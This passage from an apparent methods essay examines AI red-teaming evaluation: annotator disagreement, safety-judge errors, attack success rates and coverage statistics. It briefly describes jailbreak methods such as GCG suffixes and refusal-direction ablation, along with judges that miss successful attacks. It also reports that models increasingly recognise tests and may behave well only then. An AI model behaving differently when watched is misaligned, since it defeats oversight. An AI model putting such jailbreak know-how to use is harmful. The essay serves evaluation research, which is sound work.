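The paper doesn't give the participants' verdict, and the full report on the exercise never came out. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but some NIST categories were too vaguely defined to be useful. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

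This evidence is second-hand, and the article doesn't name the vague categories. The organisers also had reason to expect the complaint, because they designed the exercise partly in response to critics who found popular risk lists too general for most red teaming. Still, the problem is plausible. For example, one risk in the exercise was that AI tools might foster unhealthy emotional bonds with users. Without a definition of "unhealthy", a tester can't tell whether getting a chatbot to say it missed the user counts as a successful attack.

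### Differences between groups

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently. When a red teamer had tried to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group usually judged the result. The researchers also gave some of these dialogues to people outside the group. The table shows how often each set of annotators said that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule:

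| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below .01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | .37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | .01 |

These figures come from the paper's table. In the text, the last out-group figure is 30%, which would make the overall gap 15 points instead of six. The table also has a combined rate that is below both separate rates, when it should lie between them. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Most dialogues had only in-group or only out-group annotators, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the dialogues.

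In-group and out-group annotators differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to object when the user said something offensive and the chatbot didn't challenge it.

Different groups of raters can disagree widely about the same conversation. In one example from the DICES data, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

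With three annotators, the result would depend heavily on who they were. Three people picked at random from the White raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 29% of the time, and three from the Black raters about 79%. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations in that part of the data would show an equally wide gap by chance. Their analysis of all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters is better evidence, and it showed strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women.

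In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate AI-generated images. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the images, and the researchers had chosen the set partly because earlier raters disagreed about it.

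Demographics explain only some of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among the DICES ratings (an alpha of 0.24) but finds them only weakly linked to demographics. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which raters' moral values or individual habits predicted safety labels better than their demographic groups did. Values and habits are harder to measure than age or ethnicity, so teams will probably keep using demographics as a rough substitute.

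### How a scheme creates disagreement

Some disagreement comes from the categories themselves. A longer list gives annotators more ways to differ, as it does for librarians choosing subject terms.

Unclear borders between categories can cause much of the disagreement between annotators. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on about half the posts in the test set. In 43% of these disputed posts, everyone chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad and differed only over the label. Combining these two categories would have made the annotators unanimous on about 71% of the test posts.

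The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choices. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels on these border cases, the two people highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The overlap doesn't show whether the border was unclear or the annotators had different values, and the dataset contains no demographic information that might help.

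Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the two labels with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5. A scale would record small differences as small, but annotators would still disagree where the rule is unclear. In the *STAR* study, alpha was .50 on a four-point scale and .47 when the researchers reduced the answers to "broken" and "not broken". Annotators disagreed about fictional stories either way, and also about whether to blame the chatbot when a user had tricked it into a harmful reply.

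A missing facet can make two annotators appear to disagree when they are answering different questions. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both a user's prompt and the chatbot's reply but have a single "safe" or "unsafe" label for the pair. One annotator may judge the prompt and another the reply. Separate labels for the prompt and the reply would remove that confusion.

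Schemes often leave out the person at risk as well. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that raters of AI-generated images seemed to have different ideas of how sensitive other people are to harm. One annotator might imagine a suspicious student receiving the bank message, and another a confused pensioner. If the scheme recorded the intended victim, the annotators could agree that the message is more dangerous to the pensioner.

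A facet could also help with the story about the two girls. Annotators would record whether the story contains a stereotype and whether it endorses, describes or challenges that stereotype. They might agree on both answers. The team could then decide once which combinations break the rule, instead of leaving that decision to each annotator.

### Disagreement as information

Many researchers now argue that teams should treat disagreement as a signal instead of as noise. Applied to red teaming, the argument goes roughly like this:

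1. Annotators who read carefully and understand the rule sometimes still disagree.
2. Often this is because some of them know or have experienced something relevant.
3. A red team wants to know whom a reply could harm.
4. A single final label hides who objected and why.
5. So the team should keep the individual labels and reasons.

The highlighted words in HateXplain and the disagreement among experienced psychiatrists are good evidence that careful people disagree. The claim that disagreement reflects relevant knowledge is less well supported. A Black rater may recognise a reference to lynching that others miss, but another annotator may overlook a slur because he shares the prejudice behind it. A team needs the annotators' reasons to tell these cases apart.

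The argument also depends on what the team asked annotators. If the question was whether a reply broke the company's rule, an annotator's opinion that the rule is too lenient is evidence about the rule, not the reply. The company may well need to hear that opinion, but it shouldn't count the reply as a successful attack because of it.

The main objection to keeping labels that disagree is that a red team has to reach a decision. Weidinger and colleagues themselves argue that red teaming needs clear safety recommendations even when several views are legitimate. A developer can add a filter or leave it out, and knowing that 59% of raters chose "unsafe" isn't enough to decide which. This calls for a rule for making decisions, but it doesn't justify discarding the labels afterwards.

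### Which harms each decision rule drops

The choice of rule matters because different rules miss different harms. Suppose 20 annotators, four of them Asian, judge three replies. In the first, the chatbot writes a story whose Asian characters are all quiet and good at maths. In the second, a user insults Asian people and the chatbot changes the subject. In the third, the chatbot tells a parent to give a child a dangerous dose of medicine, and only one annotator, a nurse, notices.

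| Reply | Annotators who object | Majority vote | Panel of four people affected | Chance that neither of two random annotators objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 6 of 20 | Dropped | Recorded (3 of 4 object) | 48% |
| Insult ignored | 11 of 20 | Recorded | Dropped (1 of 4 objects) | 19% |
| Wrong dose | 1 of 20 | Dropped | Dropped (no parent objects) | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but the first two rows follow the pattern in the *STAR* study, where in-group and out-group annotators tended to object to different things.

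Majority vote is easy to apply and explain, but it discards anything that only a minority of annotators notice. It can also make a doubtful label look certain. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain's majority labels, its average confidence was 71% on the borderline cases it got wrong, meaning those where it contradicted the majority. The majority label is itself a questionable standard for a disputed post.

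Arbitration gives more weight to reasons. In the *STAR* study, two annotators rated each dialogue and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, an arbitrator read both explanations and made a separate judgement. Most arbitrators accepted part of each side's argument. They also identified words that needed a better definition, such as "promote" and, when applied to bull riding, "dangerous".

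A nurse could convince an arbitrator that the dose was wrong, even though 19 other people would outvote her. But if both annotators miss the harm, the case never reaches an arbitrator, as the last column of the table shows. Annotators can also disagree about whether the rule was broken without triggering arbitration, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't break the rule" are only one step apart and the threshold is two.

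A panel of those affected can catch harms that outsiders overlook, such as the stereotypes in the story. It is less obvious who should judge the wrong dose, since parents may know no more about medicine than anyone else. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals apply the medical rules, which would probably have caught the error. The researchers also struggled to recruit enough people from some groups, including non-binary people and Asian men. Muhumuza and colleagues add that reading abuse aimed at one's own community can be psychologically harmful, and that it is hard to say who speaks for a community. They recommend fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.

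A team could instead count a reply as harmful if any group objects. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something similar, adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those learned from the majority's labels. Flagging on any group's objection would miss fewer harms but produce more false alarms. If ten groups each wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, independently of each other, the team would flag about 40% of safe replies.

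Reporting the whole distribution keeps all three harms visible, because readers would see 6, 11 and 1 objections out of 20. But a single objection looks the same whether it comes from a nurse or from someone who clicked the wrong box, so readers need to see the annotators' reasons too. Large panels also take more annotation time. Annotation for *STAR* took 1,622 hours, mostly with two annotators per dialogue, and would have taken roughly 16,000 with 20.

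A reasonable compromise is to start with two annotators who have relevant experience or expertise, send every disagreement to an arbitrator, and use a larger panel only when the arbitrator can't settle the case from the definition. The team can publish the votes and reasons with its decision. It should also have specialists check a random sample of the replies that both annotators passed, since two ordinary annotators would miss the wrong dose nine times out of ten.

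## How the judge's categories decide what counts as a successful attack

Panels and arbitrators are too slow to judge 10,000 responses, so many red teams use a program instead. The program's definition of harm may not match the list of harms the team used to design its attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on data covering 15 harm categories. Its developers state that these categories reflect one deployment policy, not harm in general, and advise anyone with a different policy to relabel the data and retune the classifier. The classifier outputs only a yes-or-no verdict, so a team that uses it as a judge doesn't see the categories that shaped its training.

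Two taxonomies can also divide the same subject differently. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes another classifier, whose developers deliberately wrote separate taxonomies for training and testing. One divides weapons into "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", and the other into "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs". Judging by the names, a legal crossbow fits "Conventional Weapons" in the second taxonomy but neither category in the first.

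### Borrowed definitions of success

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 (69.7%) reused an existing harm taxonomy, four proposed a new one and 19 used none. Only five papers (6.6%) developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. In 18 papers, the researchers left the definition to the judge model. Some of these models had a long list of rules, while others had one line asking them to rate harm from 1 to 5.

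Borrowing a definition can make results easier to compare, but a team may take its prompts from one source and its judge from another without checking that both use the same definition. The review covers academic papers that describe themselves as red teaming, so companies may work differently.

### Eight judges, the same responses

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to attack two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two methods. GCG uses an automatic search to choose a string of characters to add to each request to make the model comply. Refusal-direction ablation changes the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. Eight judges scored all 2,080 responses. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand, counting 48 attacks as successful and 992 as unsuccessful.

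Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that a judge counts as successful. Specificity is the share of truly unsuccessful attacks that it counts as unsuccessful. Treating the human labels as the truth, the published error counts give these figures:

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | .69 |
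| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | .21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 16 | 16 | 67% | 98.4% | .65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe | 10 | 12 | 79% | 98.8% | .76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale with a list of harms | 7 | 24 | 85% | 97.6% | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with rules | 9 | 8 | 81% | 99.2% | .81 |

The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. It was 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3 according to the human labels. The judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 attacks that were successful according to the human labels.

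A judge can produce the right attack success rate (ASR) and still be wrong about many responses. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, as many as the human annotator, but 16 of them were false alarms, and it missed 16 that the annotator had counted. Its ASR also depended heavily on the cutoff, falling from 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes to 1.3% when only the maximum score did.

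OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. It also reads the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Only 13 of the 58 successes it counted across both models were real, although its overall success rate of 5.6% was close to the human figure of 4.6%.

The researchers excluded a ninth judge, a classifier for toxic language, because most successful responses gave harmful instructions in neutral words. It flagged only three responses, and none of them were successful attacks. A convincing fake bank message is polite, so this judge would probably not flag it either.

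Two of the eight judges ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite order. Llama-2 had the higher attack success rate under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), while Llama-3 had the higher rate under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels show no significant difference between the models.

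The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were responses to misinformation requests such as fake news or fake reviews. This classifier receives a description of the requested behaviour, so it doesn't need a misinformation category, but it counts only unambiguous examples as successful attacks. A judge can therefore miss most of one kind of harm even when its instructions cover it.

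Categories also affected the human labels. For severe harms such as hacking or weapons, the annotator counted a response as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For milder harms such as fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm. The guideline's examples don't mention fraud, so a clumsy fake bank message that would fool nobody might count as a success if the annotator treated it as hacking, but not if they treated it as fake news.

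The study has one annotator, one English dataset and two small models from 2023 and 2024. With only 48 successful attacks, the sensitivity estimates are rough, and another annotator might have counted different attacks as successful. However, *Poly-Guard* (2025) also found that safety classifiers' performance varied widely between harm categories. On average, the classifiers caught only 48% of violations of social media platforms' rules.

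### How errors change the attack success rate

A judge's count includes the successful attacks that it recognises and the unsuccessful ones that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5% of 10,000 attacks truly succeed. The judge catches 400 of the 500 successes and wrongly counts 475 of the 9,500 failed attacks, so it reports 875 successes, or 8.75%. The developer then improves the model until only 2% of attacks succeed. The judge catches 160 of the 200 successes and wrongly counts 490 of the 9,800 failed attacks, so it reports 650 successes, or 6.5%. The true rate has fallen by 60%, but the observed rate has fallen by only 26%. A model that resisted every attack would still have an observed rate of 5%.

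A missing category lowers the judge's sensitivity more for some models than for others. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks of every kind except fraud, which it never catches. If 44% of the successful attacks on a model produce fraud, the judge's sensitivity for that model is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. For a model that never helps with fraud, it is 0.9.

This difference can reverse a ranking. Here the same judge, with a specificity of 0.95, scores 10,000 attacks on each of two models:

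| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Successes caught | 250 of 500 | 360 of 400 |
| False alarms | 475 | 480 |
| Observed rate | 7.25% | 8.4% |

Model A is less safe but looks safer because many of the successful attacks on it fall into the missing category, fraud. The ranking is wrong whenever the judge's sensitivity for model A is below 0.73, which happens once fraud makes up more than about 19% of the successful attacks on A. Running more attacks would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking without correcting it.

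Chouldechova and colleagues point to results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) in which changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The two judges can't both accurately measure the same thing, but the figures don't show whether harm categories caused the difference.

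Even if a judge is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems, it can make one look more vulnerable than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system actually succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. The observed success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second.

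### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. That probability depends on the success criterion, the mix of harmful requests, and conditions such as how many attempts the attacker gets. They argue that comparing two ASRs is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability (measurement validity).

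Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningless when the attacks were tested under different conditions. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 89% for their attack, which samples answers under many settings, and 31% for GCG. But their attack had 392 attempts per request and GCG had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. In their own test, repeating each unmodified harmful request 50 times gave an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

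Comparisons between harm categories are often incoherent because nobody has checked that the prompts are equally difficult. A higher attack success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult content prompts were easier. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of prompts reflect what people ask a deployed system. It then shows which harm occurs more often per harmful request in normal use, but not which safeguard is weaker in general.

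A comparison can be coherent but still invalid if the prompts don't match their category. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One of the adult content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. If a judge counts every helpful answer as a success, a high attack success rate on these prompts is weak evidence about safety.

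### Objections

Using the same judge throughout removes differences between labelling schemes, but the judge's errors do not necessarily cancel out. Models A and B had the same judge, and it still ranked them wrongly. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the results of all its simulations, makes a limited version of the argument that such errors cancel out. However, the researchers acknowledge that their numbers depend completely on their choice of classifier, and they treat the ASR only as a rough guide to where results differ.

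Large differences in success rate usually show up even with a poor judge. Under all eight judges in Wan and colleagues' experiment, refusal-direction ablation was far more successful than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A team choosing between those two attacks could have used any of the judges. The choice of judge matters more when two models differ by one or two points, as competing models often might.

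Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticisms of ASR comparisons but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. If 1% of prompts would draw out a harmful response, a team that runs 299 independent prompts, well within the size of existing benchmarks, has less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful response. But Kaur's harm rate is the rate under a particular scoring rule. If the judge flags only half of the harmful responses, the team needs 598 prompts for the same assurance. If the judge has no category for the harm and never flags it, the team cannot get that assurance from any number of prompts.

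Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument applies mainly to exercises that produce attack success rates for comparison. Some red teams only want examples of failures. A missing category still matters to them if they read only the responses that the judge flags, because the bank message won't be among them.

### Matching the judge to the attack plan

A team can give the judge the same definitions it used to plan the attacks. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that accepts a policy as part of its input. Its default taxonomy has more than 80 types of risk, but the user can select a few, change their scope or add new rules.

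Using the same harm categories for the test plan and the judge prevents a fraud prompt from reaching a judge that has no category for fraud. But it also means the judge has the same gaps as the plan. If the plan omits fraud and the chatbot writes a scam in response to some other request, the judge may label the scam safe. A second judge with a broader list of categories could catch such cases.

More specific criteria can also make a judge more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, 730 in total. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It classified 92% of the first set and 95% of the second correctly. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the second set correctly, but 35% of the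 responses it counted as successful attacks were false alarms. JADES's developers created the first set, which might have favoured it, but it also did best on the second.

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate checklist for each harmful question, with an average of 4.3 items. For the bank message, a checklist might check whether the text names a real bank, gives a reason to act quickly and requests account details. The checklists reduced the variance between judge models by at least 76%. Attacks with reported ASRs above 90% on earlier benchmarks scored about 30% at best, but this score is the average share of checklist items completed, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of successful attacks. A checklist based on the request can also omit a harm that the attacker didn't ask for.

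Adding more judges is less reliable, because they may all have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judges with 6,642 human-labelled responses. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. On a balanced sample, their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The responses were unusually hard to judge, because a fifth judge had already flagged all of them. The annotators labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, although the paper's text gives the figure as 78%.

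The researchers also identified 41 requests that judges scored more reliably. Using only these requests raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. This would make the measured attack success rate more accurate, but it could leave out subtle harms that are difficult to judge.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the observed rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

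true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 8.75% becomes (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%. The formula works only if the judge is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has scored, which must include some it did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead corrected ASRs by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest ASR to the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but can't restore successes that the judge missed, so it would not help when the judge lacks a category.

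The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the full test. If a team measured sensitivity on model B and used 0.9 for both models, the corrected rates would be 2.6% for A and 4.0% for B, and the ranking would still be wrong. Using model A's own sensitivity, 0.5, gives the correct 5% for A. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method. Reporting it for each harm category would also make sense. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model that can estimate how a judge's scores shift with the kind of response and the model that wrote it.

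Having people label attacks for every model and category is expensive, and small samples give poor corrections when successful attacks are rare. Suppose people label 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful attacks to measure the accuracy of a judge whose sensitivity is 0.8. Even with unlimited test data, the 95% margin of error around a corrected rate of 5% would be more than five percentage points. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen attacks and estimated the rate from those labels alone, the margin would be about three points. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven judges they tested, using the human labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. Correcting the judge worked better on an easier task.

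A team that doesn't have the resources for a full correction can read a random sample of the responses its judge passed as safe. In the example with model A, the judge passes 9,275 responses, and 250 of them (2.7%) are successful attacks. A sample of 100 has about a 93% chance of containing at least one of these attacks. A reader who found a bank message in the sample would have good reason to check whether the judge detects fraud.

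## What it means to have covered a category

Even with a perfect judge, a zero next to "fraud" in a red-team report doesn't show how thoroughly the team tested for fraud. The team may have tried one fraud prompt or a thousand, and the thousand may all have been versions of the same text message. Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red teaming as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", but many papers use the word for something much narrower.

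### Four meanings of coverage

A team that says it has covered fraud could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Fraud has a test | At least one attempt at fraud |
| The failure rate is low | Enough suitably chosen attempts to put a ceiling on the rate |
| The team tried varied forms of fraud | Attempts at phone scripts, fake invoices and romance scams as well as bank messages |
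| The scheme fits real use | Evidence that the failures people run into have a place in the scheme |

The last claim is about the whole list of categories, so no amount of testing within fraud can establish it.

Papers on automated red teaming often measure coverage only by whether a run reached each category. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "Coverage Score" as the number of threat categories, out of six, that a run activates. A run could get the maximum score with one example from each category, although the paper scores severity and novelty separately.

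*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes a system for attacking AI agents, reports that the system's first 500 successful attacks reached all nine risk categories and all 12 attack strategies. Of the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy, attacks that began in the agent's internal state reached more than 95, and attacks from its surroundings reached more than 65. These counts include only successful attacks, so a pair with no successes could mean that the agent resisted or that the system never tried that pair.

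Suppose a report lists 15 categories with 20 prompts each, and the chatbot has zero failures out of 20 for fraud. In all 20 prompts, the testers asked for a fake text message from a bank, and never for a phone script or a fake invoice. Fraud was tested, but 20 attempts give little information about the failure rate, and they cover only one kind of fraud. The list also has no category for sycophancy. If the chatbot encouraged a customer to send her savings to a man she met online, the response wouldn't count as fraud because the chatbot didn't write the scam, and the report would have no other category for it.

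Teams can easily overestimate diversity because they tend to judge it by their own categories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees who reused datasets usually took their idea of diversity from the datasets' harm categories.

### What a clean result rules out

If a chatbot fails on a share *p* of fraud prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

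(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. The shortcut works well once *n* is more than about 20.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a category has only one test, a model that passes it could still fail 95% of the time. AIR-BENCH has about 18 prompts for each of its narrowest categories, so a model that passed all 18 could still fail about 15% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful replies if people sent a chatbot a million requests of that kind.

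Dividing a category makes each result less informative unless the team adds prompts. If 300 fraud prompts produce no failures, the team can put the failure rate for fraud below 1%. If the team splits those prompts among eight kinds of fraud, each kind gets about 38, and its failure rate could still be almost 8%. The report now has eight rows of zeros instead of one, which a reader might easily mistake for more thorough testing.

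A longer list of categories also gives a model more chances to pass one by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 1% in each of 15 categories. The model has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure in any given category, but a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of doing so in at least one. To be 95% confident that all 15 rates are below 1%, a team needs about 570 prompts per category with no failures.

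### Why attacks aren't a random sample

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the team drew its prompts independently and at random from the requests it wants to describe. Red teams instead look for weak spots, and each attempt builds on the last.

A team that finds a weakness and keeps exploiting it will report a far higher failure rate than ordinary users would see. A search can also get stuck on prompts that the chatbot handles well. Suppose a language model turns 30 fraud prompts into 300 by rewording each one ten times. If the chatbot always treats the rewordings alike, the team has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

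Adversarial testing can still put an upper limit on how often an attack succeeds if the team counts whole attacks instead of prompts. For example, the team could run the same automated attacker 300 times from fresh random starting points, with up to 50 prompts per run. If every run fails, the team can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds in less than 1% of runs, though a better attacker might succeed every time.

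To bound the failure rate in ordinary use, the team needs a random sample of real requests. The bound then applies to people who behave like those in the sample, and future scammers may not. The model also has to behave the same way in the test as in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass any number of prompts and still fail in use.

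Both kinds of testing are worth doing, since a random sample would probably miss a rare but catastrophic failure that a determined attacker could find. However, the formula for one does not apply to the results of the other.

### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

A low failure rate doesn't show whether a team has found most of the different ways a system can fail. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species their traps have missed. One answer is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

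chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total successes

Suppose a red team has 200 successful attacks, and 30 kinds of failure appear exactly once among them. The estimate is that about 15% (30/200) of further successful attacks would reveal a new kind of failure.

This works because each of the 200 attacks would have been new to somebody who had seen just the other 199 only if none of those was of the same kind. That is true of 30 attacks.

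The estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same method to study facts that appear only once in training data, quotes a guarantee on the method's error. For 200 attacks, the guarantee puts the estimate within about 36 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error within five points would take about 10,000 attacks. The typical error is smaller than these limits, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of common and rare failures.

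The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. Suppose the team sorts the same 200 attacks into broader categories. Fake bank messages, fake invoices and romance scams all become "fraud", and only two categories now have just one attack each. The estimate falls from 15% to 1% without any new tests.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. About one further success in 100 would need a new broad category, while 15 in 100 would show a new way of failing within or outside the existing categories. A team could get almost any estimate it wanted by changing the scheme, from zero with a single category called "harmful" to 100% if every transcript counts as its own kind.

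*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this effect outside red teaming. The study grouped short pieces of text by how many words they shared. Under its finer grouping, nearly every piece formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next piece would need a new group stayed near 100% however many pieces the researchers collected.

A red team can sensibly treat two failures as the same kind if one fix would stop both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure, which stays valid even if testers check it repeatedly during testing. In one experiment, a language model applied a similar rule, grouping failures by how developers would mitigate them. In another, a failure counted as new if its description wasn't similar enough to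 any earlier one. The limit held under both rules, but "unseen" means something different under each, so a team has to publish its rule along with the limit.

Good–Turing also assumes random sampling, and red teams can bias its estimate in either direction. Testers who keep repeating a trick that works will produce few one-off failures, which makes the estimate too low. Programs that discard near-copies, as *Rainbow Teaming* does, remove repeats and make it too high. Inconsistent labels also raise it. If one annotator writes "bank impersonation" and another writes "fake bank text" for the same kind of message, the team counts two kinds of failure seen once each instead of one kind seen twice.

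### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

The difference between having tests and having good ones also shows up across a whole field. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted them into ten risk categories and recorded how each benchmark tests its agents. Some of the categories look well covered until one reads what the tests involve:

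| Risk category | Benchmarks with this as a main subject | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | All use isolated test environments and a limited set of tools; none tests errors that cascade from one agent to another |
| Memory and state | 7 | None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses its own history |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | All use isolated test environments |
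| Environment | 3 | Almost entirely about physical hazards in the home |
| Robustness | 0 | Seven benchmarks touch on it |

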